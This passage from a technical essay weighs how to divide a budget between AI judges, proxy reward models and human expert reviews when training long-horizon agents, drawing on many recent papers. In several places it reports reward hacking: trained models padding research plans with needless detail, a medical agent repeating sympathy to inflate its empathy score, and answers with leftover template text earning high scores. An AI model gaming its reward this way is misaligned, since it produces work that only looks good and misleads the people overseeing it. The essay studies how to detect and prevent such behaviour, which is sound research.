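A stronger AI judge can check for reward hacking between expert reviews, and it costs less than the experts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 updates with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. One of its measures is the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the stronger judge rejects. The sign of reward hacking is a gap between the judges that widens during training, since a constant gap may only mean that the training judge has always been too generous.

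Such a check caught over-optimisation in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace after about 120 updates, as the plans filled up with unnecessary detail. The researchers kept the version from update 100.

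Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared its plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder experiments | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
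| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that training on a cheap grader can produce work that real experts prefer. The last row also shows what the grader missed. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less so. If the experts had reviewed a batch of plans halfway through, Goel and colleagues could have corrected the grader, but they brought the experts in only at the end because of the cost.

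### From stories to agents

Ye and Benton used no human experts, tried two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a single model with one set of instructions. Its scores typically varied by 4 or 5 points when it graded the same story again, but fifty engineers would also disagree with one another.

The outputs were also short. A proxy can score a story from its text alone, but to score step 40 of a long task it also needs the 39 steps before it as input. New batches take longer to produce too. If a full attempt takes 12 hours, the agent needs about an hour and a half to reach step 40, so producing 1,500 new designs for review would take over 2,000 machine-hours in every round. A proxy trained on those reviews might still be unreliable at step 200.

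Agent developers already use parts of this approach. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes using an automated reward, covering eight aspects of a consultation, to train an agent to question patients. People read about 50 of the highest-scoring trajectories each day, and early on they found that the agent was repeating sympathetic remarks to raise its empathy score while telling the patient very little. At ten minutes each, 50 trajectories would take one person a day to read, though a flaw like the one at step 40 would take longer to spot than repeated sympathy.

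Other projects have a model do the correcting. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent to research questions online and changes the rubrics during training, because a fixed list can't anticipate the evidence the agent will find or the habits it will develop. *EvoRS* (2026) has another model read the policy's latest answers and their scores, then repair the reward. In one case, this model found that answers with leftover template text and word-count tags scored highly, so it added a component that marks them down. In another, quite different continuations of a role-play scored within about 0.01 of each other, so it added a criterion to separate them.

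Anyone who reads the answers can see both kinds of fault. But a model with the same gaps in knowledge as the agent would still miss the lost booking dates, so experts have to write some of the new reviews.

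## Which steps to judge and how much to spend on each

Suppose the developer has $100,000 to spend on judging the hospital job. That buys about 667 one-hour reviews by engineers at $150 an hour, enough to cover every step of two attempts. The same money buys 200,000 verdicts from a judge model at $0.50 each, enough to cover every step of 667 attempts.

One way to compare these purchases is by how much information they provide. If good and bad steps are equally common, a yes-or-no verdict that is right with probability a carries

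1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

bits. Suppose an engineer is right 90% of the time after an hour, and the judge model is right 66% of the time. The engineer's verdict then carries 0.53 bits and the model's 0.075, a seventh as much. But 300 model verdicts cost as much as one review, so the whole budget buys about 350 bits from engineers or 15,000 bits from the model. By this calculation, the engineers would be the better purchase only if a model verdict cost more than about $21.

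### Errors that all the cheap verdicts share

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model matched the majority of 100 human annotators 64% to 72% of the time, close to the 66% in the example. Kohli measured how much independent opinion the panel contained with the formula

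effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no panel with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other question sets the best single judge beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

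For the price of one review, the developer could get 300 model verdicts on the database design at step 40. If their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. With Kohli's correlation, the 300 verdicts are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones and carry roughly a third of the information in one engineer's verdict. They may carry even less if all 300 come from one model.

Spreading the cheap verdicts over many different steps makes more sense, but it doesn't correct the judge's systematic mistakes. If the judge approves every design that overwrites booking dates, 20,000 verdicts on such designs will all reward the agent for the same mistake. If 67 of the engineers' 667 reviews covered these designs, the engineers would reject about 60.

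Comparing the cheap judges won't reveal a mistake they all make, because adding the same error to every judge's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two situations in which a developer has two judges, and each judge's scores are exactly the same in both situations. The best training mixture gives the first judge a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other, and no number of additional scores from these judges can show which situation the developer is in.

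Li and Cai also show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because a trained model learns only some of the judge's errors. In one example, they compare two cases in which the judges have the same average squared error of 5. The model trained on the judges' scores has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The error is higher when the judges' largest mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

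A few reliable labels can determine how to weight the judges, because with m judges at most m − 1 quantities are unknown, however complicated the trained model is. The proofs cover only simple linear learners, not agents trained with reinforcement learning. Still, they suggest having engineers spend part of their time labeling steps that the judges have already scored, to find out which judges to trust.

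### Mixing cheap and expensive labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to divide a labelling budget between correct labels, at a notional $1 each, and labels from a much smaller model, at $0.10 each. They trained Llama 3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a question about a short text is right.

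| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

They describe three regimes. In the *quantity-dominant* regime, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind, so it should buy only cheap ones. In the *quality-dominant* regime, the developer can afford enough good labels to finish training and should buy only those. The *mixed* regime lies between these, and in it the model learns roughly what the task is from cheap labels and is then corrected with good ones. With a budget of $257, buying 90% cheap labels meant spending roughly half the money on good ones.

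Two additions helped at some budgets. Putting two examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% with a $65 budget. Using the good labels on the cases where the model was least certain raised it from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget, but the developer has to pause training while someone labels those cases.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 good labels were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but 1,024 were not reliably enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten. This somewhat supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of large models should collect fewer judgements and spend more on each, although the three models differ in more than size.

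If a $150 review counts as one good label, the hospital budget buys 667 good labels, which falls in the mixed regime. A model verdict costs 300 times less than a review, rather than ten times less, so a small share of the budget buys many verdicts. Spending $10,000 on 20,000 verdicts leaves $90,000 for 600 reviews.

The exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to agents on long tasks. The study used short questions that the model could already largely answer, and the good labels were always right. The model also learned by imitating labels, whereas an agent trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit mistakes in the low-effort verdicts.

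Later work supports using a small number of careful human labels alongside many cheap ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes training reward models on preferences between chatbot answers, reports that each human label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, and these labels guided the selection of a much larger pool. Human labels made up only a couple of percent of that pool but accounted for most of the improvement.

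*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma et al., 2026) studied a different division of the budget, between examples for the model to imitate and data for reinforcement learning. On most tasks, more than half of the possible range of splits gave at least 90% of the best performance, and splits that worked for small models usually worked for larger ones too. A developer could therefore try several splits on a small agent before paying for the full set of reviews. Labels made up most of the cost in the paper's calculations, at $0.50 to $1 for a human label compared with at most $0.0003 for the computing time to train on it.

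### Steps with uncertain scores

The developer can also save money by leaving out steps whose verdicts are predictable. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to find the first error in mathematical solutions. Several small predictors in the model shared most of their parameters, and a solution went to an expensive judge model for labelling only if the predictors disagreed or were unsure about a step. This halved the labelling cost with no loss of accuracy. At 50% of the budget, the model scored 3.3 percentage points higher than one trained on randomly selected solutions.

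This method selected tens of thousands of labels, while Ye and Benton found no benefit from careful selection with a handful of labels per prompt. A budget of 600 reviews lies between the two.

Selecting only uncertain cases misses mistakes that all the predictors confidently approve. If they are all confident that overwriting booking dates is fine, for example, no engineer will see a design that does it. The developer should therefore choose some of the reviewed steps at random.

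Duan and colleagues also labelled each solution only up to its first error, because it is hard to judge whether a step that builds on a mistake is correct. An engineer who rejects the database design could stop there too, rather than assess 260 steps of work on a database that someone has to replace.

### Feedback on failures only

The record of a failed attempt may show where it went wrong, and *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide where an agent needs feedback. The agent's own model reads the whole attempt, picks up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. As with the hints that Alakuijala and colleagues used, the agent then learns to act as if it could see the correction, but the training covers only those steps.

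They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, one requiring a series of function calls and the other involving everyday apps. For feedback at every turn, they used OpenClaw-RL, which judges each action from the environment's response.

| Training | Function calls | Everyday apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Final reward only | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback at every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
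| Feedback on the first faulty step | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Feedback on up to three faulty steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Feedback on selected failures beat feedback at every turn by 13.6 percentage points on the function calls. It also cut the time per training step from 84.8 to 37.5 seconds.

Part of the gain may come from reading the whole attempt, which the method that gives feedback at every turn doesn't do. But a third method that used hindsight to correct the entire attempt scored only 30.8% and 9.7%, so the choice of steps seems to matter. In a separate test, Yeo and colleagues gave an untrained agent the same advice at different points. On the function calls, advice just before the faulty step raised the agent's success rate by 8.7 points, compared with 2.7 points for advice at the start.

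The model picked 765 steps in 631 failed attempts, or about 1.2 per attempt. At that rate, if engineers wrote the corrections, 667 reviews would cover about 550 failed attempts. Better feedback might justify the cost, since using a stronger model to write the corrections raised the score on function calls from 41.9% to 48.6%.

Finding the faulty step is harder when the error is in reasoning. Yeo and colleagues had the stronger model pick out the faulty steps independently, and it chose exactly the same step for 85% of plain execution errors but only 57% of errors in reasoning or keeping track of the situation. The overwriting design is an error of reasoning, and the attempt wouldn't even count as a failure because the hospital's system passes its tests.

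Hindsight also lets the agent influence what the evaluator sees. A developer could reduce this problem by using the complete record only to choose steps, then showing the engineer the record only up to the end of the chosen step. Adding randomly chosen steps would keep her from assuming that every step she receives led to a failure.

### How often to inspect a long attempt

If an attempt shows no sign of failure and the proxy is confident throughout, the developer has little basis for choosing which steps to inspect and might inspect at regular intervals. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) works out how long those intervals should be. It compares an AI's chain of steps to a factory line where only the finished product is tested.

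In the model, the work is in some condition after each step, such as sound or faulty. Later steps can break sound work or happen to repair faulty work, so the final result says less and less about any early step. Let Δ² measure how different the work looks just after step t depending on whether that step was good or bad. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference. After H steps, the outcome retains at most

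η^(H − t)·Δ²

and the number of attempts needed to tell whether step t was good or bad is at least

n = (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t)·Δ²)

where ε is the permitted error, the sum of the chances of mistaking a good step for a bad one and a bad one for a good one.

For example, η is 0.9 if each later step has a 2.6% chance of making sound work faulty or faulty work sound. With Δ² = 0.1, a million attempts are then enough to assess a step up to about 110 steps from the end. Emadi calls this distance the *critical horizon*. If η is 0.7, it shrinks to 32 steps. Step 40 of the hospital job is 260 steps from the end, so with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, assessing it from outcomes would take over 6 trillion attempts. The earlier estimate of 390 attempts assumed that the better design still raised the chance of success by ten percentage points at step 300.

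Running many continuations from the same point helps only a little, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Kohli's formula for the effective number of judges also applies to continuations. On school mathematics problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between continuations, so even a very large number of them would be worth only about two independent ones.

Inspecting the work partway through a task shortens the distance from earlier steps to the nearest verdict. If an engineer inspects it at step 50, step 40 is only ten steps from a verdict. When every step makes the evidence less clear by the same amount, evenly spaced inspections are best for judging the step that is hardest to assess. In simulations with three inspections in 20 steps, even spacing gave 40–47% less error for that step than other arrangements.

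Emadi's formulas also give a rough budget for the hospital job. The table uses η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, with inspections at $150 each and free final tests.

| Steps between inspections | Inspections per attempt | Attempts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 305,000 | $91 million |
| 30 | 9 | 192 | $259,000 |
| 10 | 29 | 24 | $104,000 |
| 5 | 59 | 14 | $124,000 |
| 1 | 299 | 9 | $404,000 |

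In this example, inspecting every ten steps is cheapest, at slightly more than the developer's $100,000. Inspecting less often requires far more attempts, while inspecting every step spends most of the money checking work that an inspection a few steps later could have covered. These are minimum costs and assume that every inspection is correct. An inspection after ten steps also shows the engineer the consequences of the earlier steps, so under MONA the developer would have to treat all ten as a single step.

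When some steps blur the evidence more than others, Emadi's rule is to add up ln(1/η) from one inspection to the next and inspect before the total exceeds

ln(n·Δ²) − 2·ln(1 − ε)

With 100 attempts, this limit is 2.5. The developer could leave 250 steps between inspections during routine page edits, where η = 0.99. When the agent converts old records in a way that often creates or hides faults, η = 0.7 and the developer could leave only 7 steps.

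Nobody has measured η for agents on tasks like the hospital's, and most of Emadi's tests used artificial chains. The lost booking date also doesn't fit the model well, because no later step restores the date, so an engineer could still find the fault at step 300 even though the final tests miss it. Regular inspections are therefore a reasonable default, with extra reviews for choices that are hard to undo.

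### The statistical case against step feedback

Emadi's result suggests that long tasks need step feedback. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from a stored set of N attempts with only a total reward for each, and fit a reward for every step so that the steps add up to the totals. They prove that when a developer uses these fitted rewards to estimate how well a policy performs, the error is at most of the order of

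H^(3/2)·√(C·log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions considered, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the stored attempts cover the policy's behaviour. Outcome feedback is therefore harder to learn from than step feedback by at most a factor that grows as a power of the task's length.

That factor can still be large. For a fixed error, the formula's N grows with H³, so going from 20 steps to 300 multiplies N by 3,375. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual requirement may be much smaller. Still, "no harder" here means only that the requirement doesn't grow exponentially.

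The two results also depend on different assumptions about C, the largest ratio of how often the policy reaches any situation and action to how often the stored attempts did. Jia and colleagues treat C as limited. Suppose the old policy gets each step right 90% of the time and the new one never makes a mistake. The new policy completes 40 steps without a mistake 68 times as often as the old one, and 300 steps about 50 trillion times as often. Emadi argues that C grows exponentially like this when every step has to be right, so the theorem doesn't cover such tasks.

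The two papers also differ in that Jia and colleagues treat the reward as a sum, so a mostly correct attempt still earns most of it, while in Emadi's main application one wrong step spoils the result. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete only 5% of 300-step tasks there.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) falls between these positions. It derives that step feedback reduces the number of examples needed by a factor that grows as n/ln(n) for a chain of n steps, as long as no step is redundant. The factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. By the same formula, it would be about 53 for 300 steps.

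Using fewer examples may not save money. If an evaluator judges all 300 steps of each attempt, it must give nearly six times as many verdicts as it would by judging only outcomes, even with 53 times fewer attempts. Judging every step would save money only if a step verdict cost less than about a sixth as much as an outcome verdict, or if the attempts were expensive to run.

Step feedback has worked better than outcome feedback in experiments where step labels took no extra effort to collect. Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model to label both the steps and the outcomes of 1 to 200 solutions per mathematics problem. At every amount of data, smaller models trained on the step labels were better at choosing correct solutions than those trained on the outcome labels.

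None of these comparisons settles the hospital case, because they all treat the outcome as a true measure of success.

### Step rewards that need no labels

Jia and colleagues also prove that using a policy's *advantage function* as a step reward does not change which behaviour is best. The advantage function measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. If the final test is reliable, a developer may therefore be able to compute step rewards from outcomes without paying for step labels.

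*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method for estimating how much each action contributed to a success. HCAPO shows the agent's model how a successful attempt ended, then measures the probability the model now assigns to each earlier action. It divides that probability by the average for the attempt. If the average is 0.4 and an action has 0.6, the action's share of the final reward rises by half. Training adds this signal to the usual reward for the whole attempt.

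*AttnSR* (2026) instead uses attention, the part of a language model that determines how strongly each piece of text affects the processing of later text. It traces attention back from the last step to find the earlier steps the agent drew on. Those steps get an extra reward if the attempt did better than the recent average and a penalty if it did worse.

*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents a third method, TASPO. It extracts advice from successful attempts and checks which actions become more probable when the model is given that advice. It then multiplies the attempt's advantage by a different positive weight at each step, with the weights averaging 1. TASPO improved results by an average of 10.6% over ordinary outcome training across nine combinations of task and model.

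All three teams tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| Method | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| *AttnSR* | 91.2% → 97.1% | 40.2% → 41.0% |
| TASPO (Yang and colleagues) | 78.9% → 90.0% | 75.0% → 76.4% |

The starting scores differ because the teams used different training set-ups, so the table doesn't show which method is best. For *AttnSR*, only the improvement on household tasks was clearly statistically significant. Giving more reward to later steps without using attention reached 92.3%, so most of that improvement came from the choice of steps.

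These gains are large and add no labelling cost, so a developer with a reliable final test should probably try such methods before hiring engineers. But like any method that divides up the final reward, they can't correct a misleading test.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that, in general, training on step rewards is sure to preserve the best behaviour by the outcome measure only if, in every situation, each action with the highest total step reward is also a best action by that measure. A developer wants this condition to hold for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but not for the hospital job, where the developer is paying engineers because the tests and the hospital's needs favour different designs.

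Under MONA, the developer can't use these methods, because they reward early steps for later results. The $100,000 then has to cover both routine steps and important choices. The developer could spend $10,000 on 20,000 model verdicts, $60,000 on 400 one-hour reviews and $30,000 on about 40 to 90 half-day reviews of choices such as the database design. Some of the one-hour reviews should cover randomly chosen steps that the judge model approved.

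### The sources side by side

The table lists the main sources of judgement from lowest to highest cost per judgement, except for the market, whose cost depends on the stake. An asterisk marks an estimate that rests on assumed prices, hours or error rates. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the sources.

| Source | Cost per judgement | Latency | Evidence on accuracy | Best use |
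|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards computed from outcomes | No labelling cost | Available soon after the attempt ends* | Can't correct faults that the final test misses | Long tasks with a reliable final test |
| Proxy reward model | Cents,* after thousands of expert reviews | Seconds* | Recovered 80–100% of the gain from an AI expert's own scores | Supplying rewards for a whole training run |
| Judge model, one verdict | About $0.16 for a long record | Seconds to minutes* | 65.7% agreement with experts on professional work | Screening every step |
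| Judge agent that runs the code | $17* | Half an hour* | Not measured on single steps | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| Engineer judging a debate | $50–120, plus model fees* | 35 minutes of work* | 88% with checked quotations, 58% on unfamiliar claims without them | Steps with too much material to read |
| Engineer, half a day | $340–800* | Half a day, plus any queue* | About 82%,* from 70.8% agreement between experts | Choices that are hard to undo, and checks on cheaper judges |
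| Prediction market | Up to $2,500 with a $10,000 stake* | Days for a price, up to a year to settle* | 75% right on whether studies would replicate | Facts that somebody unknown to the developer already knows |
| Twenty forecasters | $3,800* | Days, and up to a year to score them* | Five experts' majority was 48.9% right on which research idea would work better | Precise questions about future events |
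| Research project | $10,000–24,000* | Two weeks* | Pairs of conference committees agreed on 74–77% of papers | A few major decisions, and audits of shorter reviews |
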